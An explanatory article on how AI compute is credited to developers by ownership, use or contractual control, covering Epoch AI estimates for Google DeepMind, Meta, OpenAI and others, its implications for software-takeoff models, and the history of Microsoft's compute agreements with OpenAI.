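# Owned and Contracted Compute: Whose AI Chips Count as One Developer's

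## Owning, renting and controlling compute

AI compute is the computing capacity of chips designed for AI work. Developers use it to train models, to run the experiments that lead to better models, and for inference, or running a finished model for its users. The companies behind the best-known models mostly rent it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, but their AI labs get only some of them.

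The amount of compute the leading developer has depends on which chips count as its own. The choice can change the figure by a factor of three or more. This matters for models of a software takeoff, a rapid acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of hardware barely grows, because these models need a figure for the leading developer's compute.

### Units

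Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100, made by Nvidia, was the standard high-end chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so Epoch AI counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e.

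H100-equivalents usually compare chips by their on-paper processing speed, but Epoch AI warns that a chip's real value depends on the job. Generating text, for example, often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, imagines a 2027 inference chip equal to 100 H100s in processing and 200 in memory bandwidth. An estimate of how many AI researchers a company could run on such chips would be off by a factor of two if it used the usual unit.

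The other common unit is the gigawatt, which measures the electrical power a data center needs. Companies disclose it more readily than chip numbers. IT power covers the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Gross power adds cooling and other overheads, and in Epoch AI's modeling it is 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. The conversion into H100e also depends on the age of the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts of IT power once installed, while a newer Nvidia chip in a GB200 server needs about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.5 H100s. One gigawatt of IT power can run roughly 690,000 H100e of the older chips or 1.2 million H100e of the newer ones.

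### From the chip seller to the AI developer

Nvidia often delivers its chips to a firm that assembles servers. The servers then go to a buyer, usually a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and data-center companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, by some counts, Oracle) or a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. The buyer may put the servers in its own building or in one that a separate data-center operator runs. Ownership can be complicated, and Epoch AI mentions clusters that a tech company owns jointly with outside investors and clusters that serve as collateral for loans. The owner then sells capacity to an AI developer, sometimes through another middleman. Microsoft, for example, rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers.

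CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that chips took about three months to go from delivery to use, and later that year that they took a matter of weeks. This delay affects any estimate of a developer's share of the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, but only 16 million would have been running if installation lagged sales by one quarter, and 12 million if it lagged by two. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million is 8.5% of the chips sold and 14% of those running with a two-quarter lag.

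Developers usually rent compute through either a cloud service or a lease. In a cloud service, the cloud company keeps the machines running and sells access to them. In a lease, the developer gets the use of particular machines for a fixed term and often operates them itself, though the lessor still owns them. The distinction is less clear in large cloud deals, where the cloud company may set aside a dedicated cluster, a group of linked chips reserved for one customer. That customer then has nearly as much control over the chips as a lessee would.

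Two clauses can matter more than the contract's label. A take-or-pay clause commits the customer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, which protects the supplier's income but does not by itself stop the supplier from ending the contract. A notice period is the time between one side telling the other that the contract will end and the end itself. Many contracts either forbid ending the deal at will or require long notice for it, but set a much shorter notice period for a breach such as an unpaid bill.

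### Why takeoff models need the leader's share

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, models a software takeoff as a loop. Better AI supplies more cognitive labor for AI research, the labor produces better algorithms, and the algorithms make better AI. The inputs to research are this labor and the compute for experiments. Forethought holds compute constant, with no later chip purchases, so an error in the starting figure would last for the whole run.

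How much an error matters depends on whether labor can stand in for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used production functions with a constant elasticity of substitution, a standard tool in economics. In the textbook form, research output is

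$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $K$ is compute, $L$ is labor, $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and the elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-\rho)$. Suppose AI makes labor almost unlimited. If $\rho$ is positive, output grows without limit and compute hardly matters. If $\rho$ is negative, the labor term shrinks to nothing and output levels off at $\alpha^{1/\rho}K$, a ceiling proportional to compute. A lab credited with three times the chips then has three times the ceiling. Even to fit such a function one needs a compute figure for each lab, and in DeepMind's case that already means deciding how many of Google's chips to give it.

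Modelers tend to calculate a developer's compute from its share of the world's total because chip production is easier to estimate than any one company's holdings. The share also determines how much a developer could grow if the stock of hardware stayed fixed. It could then gain compute only by taking over chips that others use, so a developer that starts with 20% of the world's compute could increase its own at most fivefold.

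The 20% figure appears in *AI 2027*, a takeoff scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with colleagues in April 2025, in which the leading company is a fictional firm called OpenBrain. It comes from Dean's accompanying forecast. He starts with OpenAI at the end of 2024, when it rented about 460,000 H100s out of a world total of 8.5 million H100e, or about 5%. He expects the world total to grow 2.25 times a year, reaching 100 million by December 2027, and the leader's share to grow about 1.5 times a year. The leader's compute would then grow 3.4 times a year, and its share would reach about 20% if OpenAI is still in front, which he assumes for illustration. Elsewhere in the forecast he gives a range of 15 to 20% for the largest two or three companies, and he calls the focus on a single leader highly uncertain. By May 2026 the forecast was not obviously off course, since Epoch AI estimated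 that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of running compute at the end of 2025.

All of this is compute that the company uses. Dean also forecasts who will own the chips. In that forecast, this "leading AI company" will own about 6% at the same date, after spending some $90 billion on its own data centers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon will own 18% each, and Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) will own 9% each.

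The difference affects the takeoff because it changes how much compute the leader has for experiments. In Dean's forecast, the leader uses 35% of its compute for experiments in late 2027. That is 7 million H100e if the leader has 20 million, and 2.1 million if it has 6 million.

### Three ways to credit a chip

Owned compute is the easiest to count. Chip sellers report their sales, analysts estimate the large buyers' shares, and each chip appears once. Epoch AI's data on chip owners uses this method and credits rented compute to the cloud company. There is also a strategic case for counting by owner. When a contract runs out, the owner decides who gets the chips next, and a company with its own AI lab can give that lab more capacity without negotiating with a supplier. Epoch AI says its ownership data is meant to show which companies "control the world's AI compute". Treating the owner as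 the one in control seems fair for a chip whose rental ends next month, but wrong for one that a developer has under a firm five-year contract. Counting by owner also leaves OpenAI with almost no compute, although it runs one of the largest AI operations in the world.

Used compute covers all the capacity that serves a developer's research, training and inference, whoever owns it. It is the natural count for judging how fast a lab is moving now. It is less clear whether to include partner-hosted inference, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own services for their own customers. Epoch AI considers this debatable, and estimates that the choice changes a developer's total by around 10 to 25%. One of its reasons for doubt is that the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research.

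The core of effective control is the practical ability to decide what runs on a chip and to keep others from taking the chip back. This looks like the right thing to count for a takeoff, because a takeoff requires moving chips from one kind of work to another. In Dean's forecast, the leading company cuts the share of its compute that serves customers from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, and raises the share for experiments from 4% to 35%. The company can only do this with chips it is free to reassign, so the 20% figure is a claim about control, although Dean presents it as use.

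Control is hard to observe because it depends on contract terms that companies rarely publish in full, and on how a supplier or a government would behave under pressure. *AI 2027* describes an extreme hypothetical case in which the White House considers using the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the government direct private industry, to give trailing companies' data centers to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge in a note that it would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted.

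An invented example shows how much the counts can differ. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips and a cloud company, Harbor, owns them all. Harbor rents chips to two AI developers, Alder and Birch. Birch rents 40 chips on a five-year contract that Harbor cannot end early. Alder rents 25 on the same terms and another 20 on a contract that Harbor can end with 90 days' notice. The remaining 15 chips run Alder's models on Harbor's own service, where Harbor decides what each chip does.

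| | Owned | Used | Controlled for the next month | Controlled for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | 100 | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| Alder | 0 | 60 | 45 | 25 |
| Birch | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Alder leads by use. It also leads by control if the takeoff ends within a month, because Harbor could not get the 20 chips back in time. If the takeoff lasts a year, Birch leads by control, even though no chips have moved. A count by effective control therefore needs a time span, and forecasters disagree on how long a takeoff would last.

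### Five questions for any arrangement

Real contracts are messier than Harbor's, but the same few facts decide where a chip belongs in the table:

1. Who owns the chips?
2. Who decides what runs on them?
3. Who may end the arrangement?
4. How soon could it end?
5. Where would the capacity go?

A dedicated cluster and partner-hosted inference can sit in the same building on identical hardware, but they differ in who decides what runs. The developer and its supplier also often have different rights to end the deal. A developer that can leave at will while its supplier cannot is in a much stronger position than one bound by a take-or-pay contract to a supplier with an easy exit, even if both use the same number of chips. How soon a deal can end in practice depends on more than the contract's notice period. A supplier with a right to terminate immediately may still hesitate if the customer provides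 much of its revenue, and a developer that loses a cluster has to move its data and software before it can continue elsewhere.

Where withdrawn chips go next can double the withdrawal's effect on the gap between two developers. Suppose Harbor ends the 90-day contract and takes back Alder's 20 chips. If Harbor leaves them idle, Alder's use falls from 60 chips to 40, level with Birch. If Harbor rents them to Birch, Alder still falls to 40 but Birch rises to 60, so the two trade places. If Harbor has its own AI lab, it may use the chips there and become a competitor with 20 chips.

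## Google and Meta: chips counted by owner and by user

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and Meta Superintelligence Labs each get most of their compute from their parent companies. Each lab competes for chips with other parts of its parent's business, and Google also rents chips to outsiders. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about three times as much compute as DeepMind used, and Meta owned more than twice as much as its lab used. The estimates come from two datasets, one of chip owners and one of chip users.

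### Counting by owner

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced the first dataset in April. Epoch AI roughly estimates how many chips were sold by dividing the vendors' revenue by average chip prices. Working out who bought them is harder, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* covers that step in detail.

Google designs its TPUs (tensor processing units) with the chip company Broadcom. Through 2025 it kept ownership of all of them, though it rented some out, so Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google.

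Nvidia's customers are harder to separate. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, but not how much each one spends. Epoch AI splits that half using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, which together put Microsoft at about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue through 2024, Meta at 11%, and Google and Amazon at 8% each. It then checks the split against the companies' capital spending. Epoch AI raised Meta's 2025 share to about 13% because it seemed wrong that Nvidia chips would make up a shrinking part of Meta's spending in a year of rapid AI construction, as an 11% share would have implied.

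A share of Nvidia's revenue is not quite a share of its chips, because the biggest buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction $h$ of the market and get a discount $d$, each dollar they spend buys

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

times as many chips as the average dollar. With $h$ at about 50% and $d$ between 5% and 10%, they get 3 to 6% more chips than their spending implies, and Epoch AI adjusts their counts upward by that much. Meta also buys many chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in this market. Omdia estimated that Meta took half of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, and Epoch AI carries this forward to 2025 with a range of 30 to 60%.

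Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the total, and Meta had a little over a tenth. Google's lead comes from its TPUs. It held only about 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips, compared with Meta's 1.8 million.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records two revisions that show some of the uncertainty in the world total. On 15 April, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice and cut the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. On 30 April, it added Nvidia chips smuggled into China, which it estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

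### Counting by user

The second dataset, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, covers the compute that five US labs have for research, training and inference. The evidence differs from lab to lab. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and converts the power into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it also converts the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 into chips, using the rental prices of the time. This gives 1.64 million H100e, against 1.74 million by the first method. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when they give 506,000 and 384,000.

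Anthropic's figure is weaker because it depends on a memo its rival OpenAI wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, or that its chips may be cheaper. For SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), Epoch AI adds up the chips at two data-center sites near Memphis and allows for some smaller sites and rented capacity.

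Google and Meta have published nothing comparable for their labs. Epoch AI therefore works downward from the chips the parent owns and estimates what part reaches the lab. These are the results for December 2025:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
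| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figures come from Epoch AI's 9 September announcement. Its documentation lists 635,000 for SpaceXAI because that estimate allows for some chance that another batch of chips was already running.

OpenAI ranks first, but DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and lognormal, meaning bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that DeepMind had more compute is about 40%. Google's rank is not in doubt in this way when chips are counted by owner.

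### From Google's chips to DeepMind's

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's chip count from Google's in a few steps. It samples each uncertain input at random many times and takes the median result, so the medians below do not multiply exactly to its final estimate.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips Google owns (H100e) | 1.23M | 0.95M–1.58M |
| TPUs Google owns (H100e) | 3.73M | 3.07M–4.55M |
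| All chips Google owns (H100e) | 4.98M | 4.25M–5.85M |
| Share of these that is running | 69% | 55–88% |
| Google's running chips (H100e) | 3.42M | 2.62M–4.55M |
| Share of running chips that serves Google Cloud | 50% | 45–55% |
| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 35% | 20–61% |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% |
| DeepMind's share of all running chips | 46% | 32–67% |
| DeepMind's compute (H100e) | 1.58M | 1.01M–2.55M |

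The gap between 4.98 million and 1.58 million H100e consists of about 1.6 million that were not running yet and another 1.8 million that were running other work. Based on the median shares, about 1.1 million of those 1.8 million served Google Cloud's outside customers, and about 0.7 million ran Google products unrelated to DeepMind.

The 50% for Google Cloud is the best-supported of the shares. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google's parent Alphabet, said that around half of the company's computing capacity would go to Cloud in 2025, and the company expected just over half in 2026. DeepMind still gets some of the Cloud half, because Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses. If Cloud takes a share $c$ of the running chips, and DeepMind's work takes a share $s_c$ of the Cloud part and $s_i$ of the internal part, DeepMind's overall share is

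$$c\,s_c + (1-c)\,s_i$$

With $c$ at one half, DeepMind has more than half of Google's running compute only if $s_c$, Gemini's share of Cloud, is larger than $1 - s_i$, the share of internal compute that goes to everything except DeepMind. At the median values, $s_c$ is 35% and $1 - s_i$ is 43%, so DeepMind has less than half.

Both of DeepMind's shares involve guesswork. Epoch AI estimates the share of the Cloud half by comparing Google with its rivals. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Google third in sales of AI to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's entire inference capacity was probably under 1 million H100e, so Gemini's business use was probably also under 1 million of the roughly 1.6 to 2 million H100e in the Cloud half.

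To estimate Google's internal compute use, Epoch AI looks at a line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly shared AI research. Alphabet spent $16.76 billion on it in 2025, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development and used about 900,000 H100e for it. TPUs cost Google much less than rented Nvidia chips cost OpenAI, so similar spending could buy at least as much research compute. This suggests roughly 1 million H100e for DeepMind's research alone. The estimate is loose because the line also covers staff, legal and philanthropic costs.

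The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a larger estimate, attributing about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's split. If half of Google's compute serves Cloud and 40% goes to DeepMind's training, only 10% remains for the consumer Gemini app, the AI answers in Google Search, advertising, maps and everything else. Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, which uses a great deal of AI compute.

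Google gave no such split for 2024. Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's share at 25 to 75%, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess", and arrived at 420,000 H100 equivalents for the end of the year.

### Meta's lab and its recommender systems

Epoch AI uses the same method for Meta, which owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, with about 1.72 million running. It estimates that Meta's AI lab used 52% of the running chips, or 892,000 H100e, with an interval from 33 to 81%. It then adds 91,000 for rented chips, for a median of 996,000.

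Meta's AI lab competes for chips mainly with the company's recommender systems, the AI that picks which posts and advertisements a user sees. These systems now use large models of the same general type as chatbots, and they support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% yearly rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise for videos on Instagram, according to Epoch AI.

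Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending for the year would go to its core business rather than to generative AI. This only weakly limits the lab's share of new AI compute, because core spending includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the spending goes to AI and 51% of the total goes to the core business. Recommenders could then take as little as 21% of all spending, or 30% of the AI part, leaving the lab up to 70% of new AI compute. Some industry analysts estimate that recommenders used 50 to 60% of Meta's AI chips in mid-2025, and SemiAnalysis attributes about half of that year's additions to the lab.

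Meta's rented chips matter more for 2026 than they did for 2025. In 2025 Meta signed or reportedly signed cloud contracts with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and the neocloud Nebius, worth about $7 to 8 billion a year in total if Oracle's contract runs for six years like Google's. Little of this capacity was running by December, and Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of it was. At the price Epoch AI assumes, $1.34 per H100e-hour, the contracts would add about 600,000 to 700,000 H100e once all the capacity is running. For simplicity, Epoch AI assigns all of Meta's rented compute to the lab. The part rented from Google would count as Google's in the owners dataset and as Meta's in the users dataset, and DeepMind could not use it.

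### Shares of the world total

As with OpenAI, DeepMind's share of the world total depends on whether that total counts chips sold, as in the owners dataset, or chips running, as in the users dataset. DeepMind had 8% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and 10% of the 16 million that would have been running by then, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use.

Even 10% is probably a little low for DeepMind's share of the world total. Epoch AI reduces Google's chip count by 31% to allow for installation, but a one-quarter delay reduces the world total by only 20%. If Google installs chips as fast as everyone else, the delay cancels out, and DeepMind's share is Google's 25% of the world total times the 46% of Google's chips that go to DeepMind, or between 11 and 12%. The same calculation for Meta's lab, with its rented chips added, gives between 6 and 7%.

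OpenAI's compute figure comes from power already in use, so assuming a shorter delay raises DeepMind's total but barely changes OpenAI's. If Google had needed only one quarter to bring new chips online, about 4 million of its H100e would have been running. DeepMind's 46% share would have been 1.84 million, putting it slightly ahead of OpenAI, at 1.74 million.

By the same method, the five labs together had about 40% of running compute with a one-quarter delay and 48% with a two-quarter delay. Epoch AI had similarly concluded in May that these labs probably had less than half. Google alone already owned about 25%, which is more than the 20% that Dean's forecast gives its leading company for late 2027 and the 18% it gives Google as an owner. Someone modeling a takeoff that starts with DeepMind in the lead could therefore cite Epoch AI for either 25% or 11%.

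### Who can move chips to the lab

A lab inside a larger company does not set its own compute allocation, and at Google and Meta the public statements about allocation have come from top executives. Ashkenazi described Google's split between Cloud and other uses as a plan for the whole year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the company's new lab "industry-leading levels of compute" in 2025. Neither statement shows how quickly managers could change an allocation, or whether a lab's leaders could insist on more.

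Managers could most freely reassign the chips that serve the company's own products, because no outside customer has a claim on them. These came to about 0.7 million H100e at Google, excluding DeepMind's work, and 0.8 million at Meta. But taking chips from recommenders could reduce advertising revenue, and it is easier to favor a lab by giving it more of each new delivery. Meta seems to have done this in 2025. On Epoch AI's medians, the lab's compute quadrupled from 248,000 to 996,000 H100e, while the compute left for Meta's other uses also rose, from about 310,000 to 830,000. These medians involve a lot of guesswork, but they suggest that the lab could grow quickly without recommenders losing compute. During a takeoff with a fixed stock of hardware, giving a lab more chips would mean taking them from other uses, except for chips already bought and waiting for installation.

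Moving chips may also take engineering work. AMD chips make up about a fifth of Meta's fleet, and Epoch AI is unsure what Meta uses them for. If they mostly run recommenders, software the lab wrote for Nvidia chips might need changes to run well on them.

Google has less freedom over the chips that Cloud customers rent. These customers include Anthropic and Meta, whose contract with Google is worth $10 billion over six years. Large cloud contracts commonly run for about five years. To take chips back before a contract ends, Google would have to persuade the customer to give them up, buy out the contract or break it. Google has some room in the Cloud half because it also runs Gemini there for business customers, and it could slow or limit that service without taking back rented chips.

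Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so no outside customers used its chips. Epoch AI notes that Meta may begin selling capacity in 2026, in which case it would, like Google, own chips that outside customers use. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but it has also agreed to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips (about 280,000 H100e) from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. Those chips might serve DeepMind or Google's cloud customers.

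The parent can also move chips away from its AI division. The division has to persuade the parent to keep supplying it, whereas a developer that rents compute can hold its supplier to a contract. Epoch AI mentions industry observers who think Google's confidence in DeepMind weakened in 2026. If they are right, DeepMind's share of Google's chips could have fallen even as the total grew.

### Where Epoch AI draws the lines

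For DeepMind and Meta's lab, Epoch AI tries to count frontier AI work and basic research but not core business such as ad recommendations. It says the distinction is not clear-cut and that it has no general definition of a frontier use. DeepMind's researchers may improve Google's other products, and an image or video model could count as either. Epoch AI counts the AI answers in Google Search toward DeepMind because Gemini produces them, although DeepMind may have no say over how many chips Search uses. The 1.58 million figure is therefore a better measure of the compute behind DeepMind's models than of the compute its researchers could redirect.

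The labs' totals also differ in whether they count models hosted on cloud platforms. DeepMind's includes Gemini on Google Cloud and Anthropic's includes Claude on its partners' clouds, but OpenAI's probably leaves out the models that Microsoft runs for its own customers. Including that compute could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%, which is more than its lead over DeepMind.

"Used" here includes chips that sit idle some of the time, since Epoch AI counts the chips available to a lab. Alphabet also has not made clear whether Ashkenazi's "half" refers to power, money or computing capacity. The three would give different chip counts if Cloud customers prefer Nvidia chips and Google's own teams prefer TPUs.

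In the owners dataset, Epoch AI assigns chips informally rather than by legal title, so a data center that a company owns jointly with investors may count entirely as that company's. Epoch AI will have to decide whether to do this for Hyperion, a large data center that Meta is building. The dataset also omits Meta's in-house chips, called MTIA. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of them, but Epoch AI considers their volume in 2025 relatively low.

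### Estimates since September 2026

No newer table for the five labs had appeared by late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page has entries up to 25 November, but the users dataset there is still dated 9 September, and its figures stop at the end of 2025.

Headlines in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that the world's AI compute grew 2.6 times in a year and that Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. But Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom now also ships TPUs for Anthropic, so Epoch AI can no longer credit every TPU to Google.

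The updates for the labs themselves are only partial. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available by mid-2026, after renting some of its chips to Anthropic, and that OpenAI's compute will more than triple over the year. Epoch AI gives no 2026 figure for DeepMind or Meta's lab. Scaling up the earlier figures would assume that Google and Meta still divide their chips as they did in 2025.

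## Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI has no parent company to supply its chips, so it relies on contracts for compute. Until 2025 nearly all its compute came through Microsoft, which is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. The two companies revised their terms in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026, each time giving OpenAI more freedom to buy compute from others. In the October 2025 revision, OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft.

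### Azure as the only supplier

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, the deal made Microsoft's Azure the only cloud OpenAI could use, and Microsoft the only company that could sell OpenAI's technology to businesses. OpenAI could not buy cloud services elsewhere without Microsoft's permission.

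Microsoft could block OpenAI from using any other supplier, so it could also limit OpenAI's compute by building slowly, unless their contract guaranteed an amount. Ámbito reports that relations became strained as OpenAI's needs outgrew Microsoft's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, and that its compute then quadrupled in each of the next two years.

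### The crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by then but had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, first said Microsoft would stand by its agreement with OpenAI. Within three days he announced that Altman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest.

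More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly offered to match their pay. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a mostly new board. Microsoft got a non-voting observer's seat on that board, which it gave up in July 2024.

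The job offer was credible because Microsoft already had most of what a new lab would need. It had the data centers that ran OpenAI's models and a license to the models themselves, and Nadella said in an interview that Microsoft could carry on the work itself if OpenAI disappeared. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who left. But Salesforce had no license to the models and nothing like Microsoft's clusters, so the researchers would have had to start from scratch.

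If the staff had left, OpenAI's board would have kept the company and its contracts, including its claim on the roughly 100,000 H100e, but would have had almost nobody to use the chips. Counting chips by contract would still have credited them to OpenAI. Effective control of a cluster therefore depends partly on employing people who can run it, and in 2023 those people could threaten to leave much sooner than any contract was likely to end.

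The crisis did not test whether Microsoft could take chips back from OpenAI. Nadella had promised to honor the agreement, and no threat to cut off service became public at the time. Microsoft may also have had financial leverage over the board. Semafor reported that week that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that much of the investment was to come as cloud services instead of cash. It is unclear whether Microsoft could have withheld the rest.

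It is also hard to tell how much the compute mattered to the staff. Many were loyal to Altman. They were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which his dismissal put at risk. Both would have given them reason to revolt even if OpenAI had rented its chips from a company with no interest in AI. Microsoft's chips and licenses made it practical for them to leave together, but probably weren't the main reason they wanted to.

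### January 2025: a right of first refusal

Azure's exclusivity lasted until January 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced that it would instead have a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new capacity. This meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before taking it to anyone else. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI announce key change to their multi-year partnership* interprets this as a duty to use Azure unless Microsoft could not supply what OpenAI needed, though the holder of such a right can usually also decline business it doesn't want.

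Microsoft could keep an OpenAI order for new capacity from going to a rival by filling it, but if it refused, it could no longer block OpenAI from buying elsewhere. The announcement did not cover whether Microsoft had to match a rival's price or delivery date. If it didn't have to, OpenAI could have ended up waiting longer for Microsoft's chips than it would have for a rival's.

Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity of its own, "primarily for research and training of models". OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, stayed exclusive to Azure under a contract that ran to 2030. Research and training, which matter most in a software takeoff, were therefore the easiest work to move away from Microsoft.

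### October 2025: the $250 billion purchase

Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal nine months later, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Microsoft got a stake of about 27% in the new company, and OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). GeekWire's *Microsoft secures 27% stake in OpenAI in new deal* describes this as Microsoft trading its right of first refusal for the certainty of the purchase.

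After that, OpenAI could rent chips from anyone for research, training, or running ChatGPT. Microsoft could still stop OpenAI from moving API products to another cloud, except for US national security customers. It could also decline to supply more than it had agreed to.

The API restriction was to last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. That confirmation would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless they had already expired in 2030. A dispute during a takeoff over whether OpenAI had reached AGI would therefore have affected Microsoft's rights.

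The announcement gave no time period for the $250 billion, which makes it hard to convert into chips. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta's 2025 contracts, it would pay for about 3.5 million H100e for six years, about twice the 1.74 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that hourly chip prices rose by about 30% in 2026, which would reduce the 3.5 million to about 2.7 million. Some of the $250 billion may also go to services other than AI chips.

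A commitment this large leaves OpenAI less money to spend with other suppliers. Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the Azure purchase equals five years of spending at that rate. OpenAI has still committed more to other suppliers than to Microsoft. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730 billion of OpenAI contracts at their maximum value, and the Azure purchase is about a third of that.

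### April 2026: any cloud for any product

The third renegotiation removed the API restriction. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could now serve all its products through any cloud company. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds by then, so Microsoft was partly giving official permission for something OpenAI had already begun.

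Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new OpenAI products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley paraphrases the exception as Microsoft being "unable or unwilling". If the contract follows Microsoft's wording, Microsoft could perhaps delay a product by declining to support capabilities it could support. Under Foley's version, that refusal would free OpenAI to launch elsewhere. Neither version restricts where OpenAI does its research and training.

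The April terms also tie the payments to dates instead of AGI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Press reports put the share at 20%, though neither company has confirmed it. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue from OpenAI's models. Its license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

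### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers

The license allows Microsoft to run OpenAI's models on Azure, sell access to them, and build them into products such as its assistant, Copilot. Customers pay Microsoft, and OpenAI doesn't rent or pay for the chips used for these services.

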